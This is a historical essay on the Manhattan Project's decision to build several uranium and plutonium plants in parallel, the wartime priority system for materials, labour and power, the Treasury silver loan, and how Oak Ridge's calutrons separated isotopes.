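# The Manhattan Project's Parallel Plants as a Precedent for Crash Building Programmes

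## What was known in 1942 and why several plants were started at once

The Manhattan Project was the US government's programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers took it over in the summer of 1942 and had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Most of that went on factories for two metals that could sustain a nuclear explosion: uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium, an element almost absent from nature. Work on the factories began before anyone knew which production methods would succeed or which would finish first. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, contractors built three kinds of uranium plant, each using a different physical principle. At Hanford, Washington, the chemical company DuPont built reactors to make plutonium. The project is probably the best-known crash programme, a project that accepts much higher cost and waste to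 finish sooner.

### Why a bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy each split released, and Frisch named the process fission. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two. If those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which produces steady heat if it is controlled and an explosion if it is not.

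No amount of natural uranium will explode. It is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but have different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, and only 0.72 per cent is uranium-235. By March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. A bomb has to run on fast neutrons, because a reaction carried by slow ones would blow the metal apart before much of it had fissioned. Fast neutrons do split uranium-238, but not readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nobody could test whether they would sustain one in uranium-235, because nobody had enriched samples. But in July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*,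 2010).

Plutonium offered a way round the rarity of uranium-235. When uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs a neutron, it turns into element 94 after two radioactive decays. Glenn Seaborg identified this element at Berkeley in February 1941 and later named it plutonium. By May he had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. A reactor could therefore make bomb material from uranium-238, and because plutonium is a different element from uranium, it could be extracted chemically.

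Chemical methods were no help in separating the two uranium isotopes, which left only the difference in their masses, three units in 238, or a little over one per cent. Several of the methods also needed uranium as a gas or liquid, in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Its six fluorine atoms make the relative difference smaller still, because one molecule weighs 352 units and the other 349. At a given temperature the lighter molecule moves faster by a factor of the square root of 352/349, or 1.0043, so one pass through a perfect porous barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Going from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio by about 1,240, which would take some 1,660 such passes. Real barriers separate less than perfect ones, and the diffusion plant that American planners had in mind at the end of 1942 had 4,600 units.

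### The production routes

Electromagnetic separation bends a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field. Lighter ions curve more sharply, so the beam splits in two, and each part is caught in its own collector. A single pass separates the isotopes to a high degree, but only in minute quantities. In 1940, one laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, set out to increase output by converting cyclotrons, particle accelerators with very large magnets, into separators called calutrons.

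In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium hexafluoride against a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. The gas that gets through goes on to the next barrier in a chain called a cascade. Dunning and Harold Urey led this work at Columbia. The principle was old and undisputed, but the barrier was in doubt because it needed millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and had to survive a corrosive gas.

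A centrifuge spins the gas in a tall cylinder, so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia led the development and received much of the early money for isotope separation. A useful plant would have needed tens of thousands of centrifuges, depending on the size of the rotor, all running at high speed without vibrating until they broke.

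Philip Abelson used thermal diffusion to separate uranium isotopes. He held liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot inner pipe and a cold outer one. The lighter isotope drifted towards the hot wall, and convection carried it to the top of the column. The government's Uranium Committee considered the method in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing. Abelson continued the work for the Navy, so thermal diffusion played no part in the choices of 1942.

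For plutonium, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard proposed a "pile", as reactors were then called, made of uranium lumps set in a large stack of graphite. The graphite acts as a moderator, slowing neutrons so that they split the few uranium-235 nuclei in natural uranium and keep a chain reaction going, while spare neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Workers would then have to dissolve the intensely radioactive uranium and extract the plutonium chemically. Arthur Compton gathered this research at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago in the spring of 1942. No pile had yet sustained a chain reaction, and nobody had made enough plutonium to see.

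Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms weigh about twice as much as ordinary hydrogen, makes a better moderator than graphite. The Allies had almost none. The French physicist Hans Halban held 165 litres in England, and the only plant that had made it in quantity was in German-occupied Norway. A production reactor would have needed far more, so the Americans treated heavy water as a reserve in case graphite did not work well enough, and ordered plants built to make it.

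### Ways of building before the answers are in

The project next followed parallel paths, meaning that it pursued different technical approaches to the same goal at the same time because nobody knew which would succeed or finish first. Suppose a town must have clean water by next summer, and its engineers cannot tell whether a sand filter or a charcoal filter will work on the local river. With more time, they would test each in a pilot plant, a small working version (DuPont's engineers called theirs a semiworks), and then build the better one at full size. To meet the deadline, they build both at full size straight away and accept that one may end up as scrap.

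The town can also pour foundations and order pumps while the laboratory is still testing the charcoal. Overlapping research, design, construction and operation in this way is called concurrency, and it means that crews may have to break up new concrete when a test goes badly. If the sand filter works and the town orders six more from the same drawings, that is replication, which adds capacity but does not answer any technical question. If the pipe from the river takes ten months to lay and the filters take six, extra workers on the filters will not bring the opening day forward, because the pipe is on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finishing date.

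### Conant's slower horse

Vannevar Bush and James Conant ran the atomic programme before the Army did. Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for war research, and Conant, the president of Harvard, was his deputy for the uranium work. On 9 March 1942 Bush told President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944 if everyone hurried. Roosevelt replied within two days that the work should go forward with due regard to time.

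Conant then had to advise on which method to back, and wrote Bush a memorandum that historians of technology have quoted ever since. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) dates it 14 May 1942 in one place and 14 April in another. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account, which the government released in August 1945, gives 14 May and places the memorandum shortly before a meeting of the programme's scientific chiefs. They met on 23 May, so May is right and April looks like a slip.

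Conant counted five methods with about equal prospects: the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the graphite pile and the heavy-water pile. All were about ready for pilot plants, and taking all five to production would commit some $500 million. But unforeseeable delays might make one method six months or a year slower than another, and Conant warned that discarding any of them at that stage might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

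Conant was insuring against delay more than against failure. Suppose each of the five methods was equally likely to run anywhere from zero to twelve months late, and that their delays were unrelated. A method chosen at random would then be six months late on average, while the fastest of the five would average only two. Economists later modelled this effect formally. In practice the delays were related, because the five methods drew on the same scientists and scarce materials, and running them all could slow each one down.

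On 23 May the chiefs failed to agree on a favourite method. They recommended taking all four to pilot plants and full production planning; later documents speak of four methods because the chiefs were by then counting the two piles as one. Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, says Conant accepted this result out of despair at the lack of consensus rather than enthusiasm. Conant's main argument was that if several routes looked workable to the Americans, German scientists would probably find one too. They had started in 1939 from the same facts and might be as much as a year ahead. "Three months' delay might be fatal", Conant wrote, if a dozen or so bombs could decide the war. The case for a large commitment was much weaker if bombs would merely supplement other weapons.

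The project's leaders kept every method going partly to avoid a dispute among scientists, as well as to find out which would work best. Conant admitted to Bush that unless every group got approval to proceed, some disappointed scientists would complain to the country's leading physicists or to the public. It is hard to say how much this concern influenced the decision.

Bush took over Conant's views almost word for word in a report of 13 June to Roosevelt's senior advisers. The physicist Cameron Reed, who has worked through the project's archives, summarises it as an $85 million plan for a centrifuge plant, a pilot-scale diffusion plant, an electromagnetic plant, a heavy-water plant, a reactor and more basic physics. Smyth writes that Bush, Conant and the Army's General Wilhelm Styer thought it unsafe to concentrate on a single method, but they also warned the president in the report that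 the programme could not move fast without taking people and materials from other war work. They proposed starting with whatever interfered least. Roosevelt asked Bush, "Do you have the money?" and then approved the plan on 17 June.

At this stage Bush and Conant hoped to cut the four methods to one, or at most two, within six months, and they did not expect to build several full-size plants.

### Groves and the factor of ten

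The Army's first months went badly. Colonel James Marshall, whom the Corps of Engineers had put in charge, postponed buying the Tennessee site and could not get a high enough priority rating, which determined whose orders manufacturers filled first. On 17 September 1942 the Army gave the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to secure both the site and a better rating. A Military Policy Committee, chaired by Bush with Conant as his alternate, became a kind of board of directors.

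On 5 October Groves first visited the Chicago laboratory. *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an excerpt from his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, describes an afternoon with Compton and about fifteen senior scientists, among them Fermi, Szilard, Eugene Wigner and James Franck. They discussed how much plutonium or uranium-235 one bomb would need, which would determine the size of every plant. Groves asked how accurate their estimate was, expecting to hear 25 or 50 per cent. They said they thought it was correct "within a factor of ten". If they estimated a hundred pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from ten to a thousand. Groves compared his position to that of a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

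The story rests on Groves's recollection, written many years later, but documents from the time make it easy to believe. In November 1941 a committee under Compton estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that will explode, at between 2 and 100 kilograms. In June 1942 the working figure for a bomb was 5 to 10 kilograms. By December it was about 15 kilograms to explode at all and 25 for good efficiency, the latter two and a half to five times the June figure.

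Building several kinds of plant in parallel could not correct an error that large, because all of them would be too small. The error did give planners a reason to prefer designs that could be expanded. A plant that is too small can be supplemented by building more of the same equipment, which is easier when the process uses many identical units.

### What the autumn reviews recommended

The number of competing methods was supposed to fall over the summer, but only the centrifuge was dropped. Parts of Westinghouse's model centrifuge kept failing in trial runs because of severe vibration, and by late October Conant was calling the method the "weakest horse". The Military Policy Committee cancelled it on 12 November, on the recommendation of Groves and Conant, and the scientists' executive committee agreed two days later.

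The decision to drop the centrifuge was sound for a project with two or three years to run, but it did not show that the method was physically unworkable. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, points out that the centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941 and later became the preferred method of poorer countries. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Britain's MAUD committee had endorsed only gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge. The Americans later built plants for all of these except the centrifuge.

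The two November meetings put the pile and the electromagnetic plant ahead of gaseous diffusion, which had yet to yield any uranium-235. Some of the scientists had considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, until Conant dissuaded them. Groves then asked for a final review. Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began touring the laboratories with three DuPont men on 18 November, and within about two weeks they had reversed the ranking.

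*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), which the Military Policy Committee sent to its superiors on 15 December, records the conclusions of Lewis's group. The group assumed a need for 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 15 kilograms of plutonium a month, roughly enough for one bomb. They judged that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success and recommended starting at once on a plant that would produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, for about $150 million. They thought the pile might give the earliest result, despite many uncertainties, and proposed building piles to produce 600 grams of plutonium a day, for about $100 million.

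They did not think the electromagnetic method, as it stood, could solve the military problem. Producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 cells, the individual separating units. They suggested a plant of 110 cells, costing about $10 million, to supply the first hundred grams for physicists to measure. At that price per cell, 22,000 cells would have cost $2 billion, five times the budget then under discussion for the whole programme. If Lawrence had raised the output of each cell fivefold, which the group thought not impossible, the plant would still have cost around $400 million.

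Conant objected that a diffusion cascade delivers nothing useful until the whole plant is running, whereas each electromagnetic unit starts collecting uranium-235 as soon as it works. Lawrence's method might produce a bomb in 1944 if all went well, and Conant also thought uranium a better prospect for a weapon than plutonium. On 10 December the two sides settled on an electromagnetic plant of intermediate size. In his December report, Bush put it at 100 grams a day for $10 million and noted that it would probably grow during construction. It would have to grow because, by Lewis's figures, 100 grams a day required 2,200 cells, twenty times the number that $10 million was supposed to buy.

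Two competent reviews, conducted a few weeks apart and using much the same evidence, had ranked the three surviving methods in nearly opposite orders. This strongly supported the worry Conant had raised in May. Bush reminded the president's advisers that the hope in June had been to narrow the choice to one or two methods. He reported that the committee had reached three, and wrote that it did "not seem safe at this time to narrow" any further.

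There were also reasons other than speed to keep the pile in the programme. Bush noted that Germany seemed to be following that route, and that the United States ought to have atomic power after the war even if no bomb was ready in time to affect the war. Working on two bomb materials also guarded against one of them failing to explode. Physicists put the odds that uranium-235 would explode at 95 per cent or better, but they would not be sure of plutonium until they had about half a kilogram to test.

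### Pilot plants, skipped or overlapped

In May and June the plan had been to build pilot plants first. The November meetings dropped that stage for all three surviving methods. Gosling writes that the project eliminated it entirely, against all manufacturing practice, and that this later led to shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. The papers of December 1942, however, show that the pilot stage for diffusion overlapped with the main plant. A ten-stage diffusion plant was already under construction and due for completion by the middle of 1943. Bush's committee expected it to help greatly with the engineering of the 4,600-unit plant, but did not intend to wait for it before designing and building the larger plant.

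Lewis's group wanted to build a pilot pile and the full-scale piles at the same time, while the scientists' executive committee, meeting on 9 December, recommended skipping the pilot. DuPont did build a semiworks, or pilot plant, at Oak Ridge while it designed the Hanford reactors. The 110-cell electromagnetic plant had effectively started out as a pilot plant, and the compromise made it bigger.

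Groves ordered work on the plutonium plant to begin before anyone had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont had warned him in the autumn that nobody yet knew whether the reaction would work, and that even under the best conditions mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. On 1 December he told the company to start design and construction anyway. Fermi's experimental pile, built under the stands of a Chicago football ground, achieved the first such reaction the following afternoon.

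Several plants were started at once to save time. Bush's committee estimated that if construction of the pile and diffusion plants began immediately, with top priority for materials and labour, there was an extremely small chance of reaching a rate of one bomb a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The committee thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Waiting for a pilot plant, due in mid-1943, would have delayed the start of the main plant by at least six months, about as long as the German lead they feared.

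On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale diffusion and plutonium plants, the compromise electromagnetic plant and the heavy-water plants. Gosling gives the sum in Bush's report as half a billion dollars. The figure in the report is about $400 million, of which $85 million was already in hand and $315 million was to be requested from Congress in 1943. The plants listed in the report add up to $280 million, and the rest was for materials, operation and other expenses. Bush's committee added that nobody could estimate the total even approximately because so many factors were completely unknown, and the final total was more than five times the $400 million.

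### How they explained it afterwards

In his memoir, Groves presents all this as settled policy. Lenfle quotes him as saying that he decided "almost at the very beginning" to abandon normal orderly procedure and build on whatever meagre laboratory data existed, and that the project always assumed success long before there was any basis for doing so. The first claim fits what Groves did from November onwards, but it leaves out the June plan to build several pilot plants and then choose, and the choice was never made. The second does not fit the December report, which came from a committee that included Groves. That report gave odds, some of them very poor, and warned that without the highest priorities the project might not be worth continuing for wartime use.

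Groves later gave a different explanation for why the centrifuge was dropped. In a 1960s interview with Groueff, *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, he recalled that the Virginia group worked academic hours and took holidays. That may be true, but the reasons recorded in 1942 were vibration, broken parts and the number of machines needed.

Conant, by contrast, disowned the decision. When the journalist Stephane Groueff brought up the spring of 1942 in *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), Conant remembered nothing about the meeting and said, "I didn't recommend anything." The record of 23 May partly supports this, since it lists Conant as not voting, but the memorandum of 14 May and the letters that Hershberg quotes leave little doubt that Conant favoured the decision. Conant was firmer that the committee had recommended an all-out effort only *if* the urgency of the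 war justified one, and that only the president had the information to judge that. Conant did claim to remember the fight for priority over other people's steel, copper and labour, which he said was "what the thing really all turned on."

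## Wartime priority for materials, labour and power, 1942–1945

By 1942 American factories had more war orders than they could fill, and a customer could not get ahead just by offering more money. The War Production Board, a civilian agency Roosevelt created that January, decided whose orders came first. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army command that ran the bomb project, devoted a volume of its official history to its dealings with this system. Its officers agreed with Conant about how important priority had been, and wrote that without it the project "could not have succeeded". They were judging their own work, and the cases they recorded support the claim much better for some shortages than for others.

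### How a rating moved an order up the queue

When a contractor at Oak Ridge needed electric motors, for example, it put the project's priority rating on the purchase order, and the manufacturer had to accept the order and schedule it ahead of any with a lower rating. The ratings that mattered to the project were, from highest to lowest, AAA, AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3. An officer from the Manhattan District asked the manufacturer for a delivery date. If the date was too late, the officer sent the details to the District's liaison office in Washington, which could get a higher rating for that one order. Officers kept visiting the factory while the work went on. They pressed its suppliers, found it extra workers, arranged air freight and sometimes gave the workforce a pep talk.

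Ratings became less effective as more customers obtained high ones, and every order moved ahead of others interrupted other work. In February 1943 the Board began freezing the production schedules for certain critical products for fixed periods. Ratings could not change a frozen schedule, but the Board could by issuing a directive, a written order requiring a named manufacturer to insert a job, move it forward or divert goods from one customer to another. The District received several thousand directives and believed it had benefited from them more than anyone else in the war effort.

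Machine tools, the lathes and boring mills that cut metal parts, had a separate ranking called an urgency standing. The armed forces got three-quarters of all new machine tools, and the Army and Navy Munitions Board ranked military programmes against one another for that share. The Controlled Materials Plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency forecast its needs every quarter, and the War Production Board divided up the expected supply. The project therefore needed an allotment of metal as well as priority for whatever a factory would make from it.

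The project forecast its material needs poorly because its engineers were still designing plants already under construction. A mid-quarter design change could lead to an emergency request for one metal and a surplus of another. The Manhattan District returned its surpluses and always received the allotments it requested.

### A modest rating for a secret project

The Army gave the project its first priority rating, AA-3, on 23 July 1942 (25 July in some accounts). Later authorisations added to it piece by piece.

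| Date | Authorisation | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | AA-3 | The whole project, on a par with other war construction |
| 26 September 1942 | Power to assign AAA | Items the project could not otherwise get in time |
| 12 February 1943 | Power to assign AA-1 and AA-2X | Single orders for which AAA would be excessive |
| 16 March 1943 | Urgency standing "No. 1 – Miscellaneous" | New machine tools |
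| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X | The whole project |
| June 1943 | Exemption from the Board's prior review | Purchases of machine tools and capital equipment |
| 17 May 1944 | Emergency procedure | Disputed requests, with 24 hours to settle each before an appeal |
| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 | The whole project |

AA-3 was a low rating for a programme that the president wanted finished as fast as possible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had barred construction projects from using AA-1 and AA-2, which they reserved for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane petrol. An AA-3 rating also made the project look like any other war building job, which the Army valued. Its officers thought they needed AAA only for the few items that would otherwise hold up a plant, and not for supplies such as lumber and nails.

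As soon as he took over, Groves sought the power to assign AAA priority ratings. According to Stephane Groueff's book *Manhattan Project*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *don wilson gets the groves treatment*, Groves drafted a letter to himself for Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign. Nelson's first answer was "No! Absolutely not!" But a letter over Nelson's name, dated 19 September 1942, states that he was "in full accord" with letting the District assign the ratings, and the Army put the arrangement into effect a week later.

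The Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating. The project could not give one without revealing what it was doing, so its own liaison officer in Washington issued the ratings and reported each one within 24 hours. According to the District, no other agency had this power.

The project's ordinary rating, AA-3, was now far below its exceptional one, AAA. Early in 1943 the project wanted about $5 million of equipment from General Electric. More than 80 per cent of the orders at the five plants concerned already carried AA-1, and the company could not schedule an AA-3 order. Groves complained that he had to use AAA where AA-1 would have been enough, to the detriment of other buyers, and within a week he had permission to assign AA-1.

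The rises in the project's general rating in 1943 and 1944 mostly kept it level with other construction, whose ratings were also going up in what the District called a "gradual inflation of priorities". A restricted list used to guide officials in assigning workers showed the project's true rank. In the May 1945 edition, the project shared the top class only with certain aircraft carriers, and it took precedence over them whenever their needs conflicted.

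From October 1942 to March 1946 the District issued a little over $77 million of AAA certificates, about 3.5 per cent of the project's cost. This was still a large share of all AAA certificates issued nationally. Between October 1944 and February 1945 the project accounted for $9 million of the $22 million total, nearly twice as much as the rest of the Army.

Secrecy also caused problems that these special powers were not designed to handle. When natural gas ran short in the winter of 1944–45, officials ranked factories by their importance to the war to decide whose supply to cut. They did not know that Corning Glass, National Carbon and several other firms were essential to the project, so the liaison office had to get the factories reinspected in a hurry. A year earlier, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had complained to Nelson that recent publicity for landing craft and high-octane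 petrol was starting to affect the work of the project, which could not respond with publicity of its own.

### The Treasury's silver

Preliminary plans in the summer of 1942 called for 5,000 tons of copper for the electromagnetic plant's enormous magnets, according to The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin enthusiasts. Copper was so scarce that taking this much would have seriously interfered with other programmes, especially making shells. The Treasury held large stocks of silver, which conducts electricity slightly better than copper. Because silver is also denser, replacing 5,000 tons of copper would have taken about 5,500 tons of silver, close to the District's first estimate of 6,000.

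On 3 August 1942 Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who later headed the Manhattan District, called on Daniel Bell, the Under Secretary of the Treasury, about borrowing silver. Leon Love, who wrote an informal history of isotope separation at Y-12, recalled in *Electromagnetic separation of isotopes at Oak Ridge* (Y-12 National Security Complex, 2011) that a Treasury spokesman objected to the Army's unit of measurement because the Treasury counted silver in ounces. Bell agreed to the loan after the War Department promised to guard the silver at all times.

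The first silver bars left the West Point depository in October 1942, The E-Sylum reports. Over the next two years, according to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*, contractors melted more than 14,000 tons and cast the metal into parts for coils and busbars, the heavy conductors that carried current around the rows of magnets. Manufacturers made the coil silver into strips before winding it. The loan grew to about 14,700 tons as the Army enlarged the plant.

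It is not clear exactly where all the silver went. Love counted about 800 coils in the plant's first stage, Alpha, all of them silver, and about 150 silver coils in the second stage, Beta, roughly half the coils there. But according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts*, George Banic told a Smithsonian interviewer that only about half the Alpha buildings used silver, along with two of the Beta buildings.

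Accounts also differ on the loan's value. The District put it at $250 million, while the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Our Hidden Past* gives $600 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the price used for the silver. Figures in Time's wartime report *mining silver in uniform* imply that the government had paid about 58 cents an ounce for its silver, although it officially valued the metal at $1.29. At those prices, the loan of about 429 million troy ounces comes to about $250 million and $550 million.

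The same *Time* report casts some doubt on the District's belief that other war plants had borrowed only very small amounts of silver. It described plans to send more than 40,000 tons of Treasury silver to war plants, including at least 14,000 tons to the aluminium company Alcoa. Alcoa may have received less than planned, but the plans show that others besides the Army considered silver as a substitute for copper.

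After the war, workers took the machines apart, scrubbed the equipment to recover silver shavings and swept the workshop floors. All but 67 tons of the silver went back to the Treasury. The rest stayed at Oak Ridge in magnets that separated isotopes for medical research, until the government returned it on 1 June 1970. The total loss was 36 thousandths of one per cent, or about five tons, according to The E-Sylum. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) gives a rounded figure of 0.04 per cent. Some retellings give the loss as one thirty-six-thousandth of one per cent, which would be about eight pounds and is surely a mistake.

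### Finding and keeping workers

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment by the project's contractors at 125,310, in June 1944. Total hiring was several times higher. Using charts from the District's personnel records, Wellerstein counted about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 and estimated that about 485,000 of them took place before the war ended. His estimate assumes monthly turnover of 17 per cent across the whole project, although turnover varied a great deal between sites and jobs. The totals may also count people twice if they left and came back.

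Monthly turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20 per cent. At that rate, a contractor would have had to hire another 2,400 people to keep 1,000 jobs filled for a year. At Oak Ridge, turnover was 17 per cent among construction workers but only 6.6 per cent among the people who ran the plants. Three Hanford construction workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26 per cent cited their own illness, 14 per cent a different job, 13 per cent illness in the family, 13 per cent working conditions and 7 per cent living conditions. Only 2 per cent complained about wages, though some of those who took other jobs may have wanted better pay.

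Priority helped the project recruit workers more than it helped keep them. The Manhattan District says in the personnel volume of its history that it was the first organisation to use a system of manpower priorities. Under this system, the US Employment Service sent job applicants to the project before offering them any other work. Travelling recruiters covered areas chosen by the War Manpower Commission, which controlled civilian labour, and the building unions supplied most of the skilled construction workers. Workers who quit while still needed could not get a certificate of availability and were in theory barred from other jobs for 60 days. The turnover figures suggest that many left anyway.

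Recruiters could not find enough workers in some trades, so the District borrowed electricians from their employers for 90 days at a time. The War Manpower Commission forced other firms to release machinists and toolmakers, despite protests from those with urgent war work of their own.

### Power for Oak Ridge and Hanford

Oak Ridge drew its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. In his memoirs Nichols claimed that the site had used one-seventh of all electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against national statistics and found it much too high. In August 1945, its wartime peak, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average load of 269 megawatts. The country was generating about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours a month, so the site's share was 0.9 per cent.

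Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the TVA. Equipment at Oak Ridge could deliver up to 310 megawatts, including 200 to the electromagnetic plant. That total was about an eighth of the TVA's capacity in August 1945. The TVA's capacity had grown from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 to 2,507 at the Japanese surrender, an increase more than three times Oak Ridge's maximum draw. The project had chosen a region where supply was expanding, which probably helped it as much as any priority rating. The gaseous-diffusion plant also had its own power station. Work on the site began in June 1943, and Gosling writes that the station became the largest steam-electric plant in the world.

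Hanford took its power from the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold electricity from federal dams in the north-west. The District worried more about interruptions than about total supply, because even a short interruption could have been disastrous once the reactors were running. Engineers installed automatic switching equipment to reduce the risk. In September 1944 the War Production Board also ordered Bonneville to supply Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its contracts, but Bonneville never had to use the order.

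### Shortages that a high rating did not cure

Priority worked best on things that factories already knew how to make. The Board issued about 1,200 overriding directives to steel mills and foundries for the project. Liaison officers got its freight through several railway embargoes in the winter of 1944–45 without a recorded delay. Even with standard goods, the project sometimes did better by bypassing the queue, as it had with the silver. It obtained about 4,000 used machine tools along with some 5,000 new ones. When the Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 tools in early 1944, manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. The liaison office heard that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster factory on Long Island. It posted an officer there to stop rival claimants from removing the tools, kept Army trucks waiting and eventually got all 70.

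Skilled labour was much harder to get by decree. Allis-Chalmers, a machinery company in Milwaukee, was making blowers to pump gas through the diffusion plant, and had fallen badly behind by March 1944. The Board froze the schedule for 810 blowers, and in April the District added AAA ratings worth $2.5 million. By July the company was still going to miss the date, so the Board issued an overriding directive, but production continued to lag. These measures had given the blowers priority without adding workers to make them. At a meeting in late July, the company, the Army, the Navy and the Board concluded that the factory needed about 300 more machinists. Another directive on 4 August moved them from the company's main plant, and the schedule for the 4,880 blowers still on order now ran to March 1945.

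The parallel plants also competed with one another. In June 1942 Bush's report had proposed giving the highest priority to the most promising plants and ranking the others lower, but once all the plants were urgent, a priority rating could not distinguish between them. By the spring of 1944 Thordarson Electric in Chicago had more than 100 AAA orders for transformers and similar parts from almost every branch of the project, and each contractor insisted that its own job was the most important in the war. Thordarson's managers did not know what to make first, so the liaison office had to schedule virtually all of the factory's output for about a year.

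High priority also encouraged careless ordering. The District admitted that its contractors and scientists knew they were working on the country's top job and assumed they would get whatever they asked for. Because research, construction and production overlapped, the contractors and scientists often worked out what they needed at the last minute. Officers could hurry a part through a factory only after an engineer had finished drawing it, and they spent some factory visits clarifying designs and specifications. Nor could a high priority rating ensure that an untested component would work. The first silver-wound magnets at Oak Ridge broke down and had to go back to the manufacturer.

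Patterson told Nelson in January 1944 that the project's needs had not seriously interfered with other important programmes, but he was asking for stronger support at the time and so had a reason to play down the damage. According to the District's own history, its late orders tended to upset production and delay other important work, and the Board and the Army's supply command complained about this constantly. In the summer of 1944 the District took about 95 per cent of the alloy-steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company in Ohio, which conflicted with programmes for high-octane petrol, ammunition chemicals and rayon tyre cord. On another occasion it took a piece of manufacturing equipment bound for the Soviet Union and replaced it before the Russians had prepared their shipping instructions.

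The District was probably right that the project could not have succeeded without priority, at least by 1945. In early 1943, General Electric would not even have scheduled the project's order under an ordinary rating. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) reports that Japanese bomb research could not keep a high priority as scarcities grew. This is consistent with the District's view but adds little support, because a country that short of materials would have struggled to build such plants under any system of ratings. The United States could give one project priority because the project was small relative to the economy. At its peak it employed about 0.2 per cent of the American labour force, so most of the factories and workers it did not need could continue their war work.

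## The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, 1943–1944

The electromagnetic plant, codenamed Y-12, was the first of the Oak Ridge uranium plants to start construction and to deliver uranium-235. As Conant had pointed out, each calutron could start collecting uranium-235 as soon as it worked. But one calutron could not make a useful amount, so the Army set out to build hundreds before a production model had run.

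### How a calutron separates isotopes

A calutron is a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet. An electric arc turns the vapour of a uranium salt into ions, atoms that have lost an electron and so carry a positive charge. A high voltage pulls the ions through a slit in a beam. The magnetic field bends the beam into a half-circle, and two pockets on the far side catch the two isotopes.

Parkins (2005), in *The Uranium Bomb, the Calutron, and the Space-Charge Problem*, gives the physics as someone who worked on the machines at Berkeley and Oak Ridge. A voltage V gives every ion of charge e the same energy, so an ion of mass m reaches a speed v such that mv²/2 = eV. In a magnetic field B the ion then moves in a circle of radius r, where mv = eBr. Eliminating the speed gives:

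r = (1/B) × √(2mV/e)

Heavier ions therefore follow wider circles. At 35,000 volts and 0.35 tesla, typical values for the first stage of the plant, uranium-238 follows a circle with a radius of 1.19 metres, and the radius for uranium-235 is 7.5 millimetres smaller. After half a turn each ion is a full diameter away from the slit, so the beams are 1.5 centimetres apart, twice the difference in radius.

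The gap between the two isotopes is wide enough for separate collecting pockets. Collecting enough uranium was much harder, because positive ions repel one another and a strong beam should spread until the isotopes overlap. Parkins calculates that with beams weak enough to avoid this, 1,000 units running continuously would have needed more than five years to collect one kilogram of uranium-235. German and Japanese scientists gave up on the method for this reason.

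Strong beams turned out to solve the problem. They knock electrons off the traces of gas left in the tank, and the beam's positive charge traps those electrons, which cancel the repulsion. Parkins and two colleagues at Cornell University discovered this in 1941 while separating lithium. The best wartime calutrons ran at about 400 times the current that the repulsion would otherwise have allowed.

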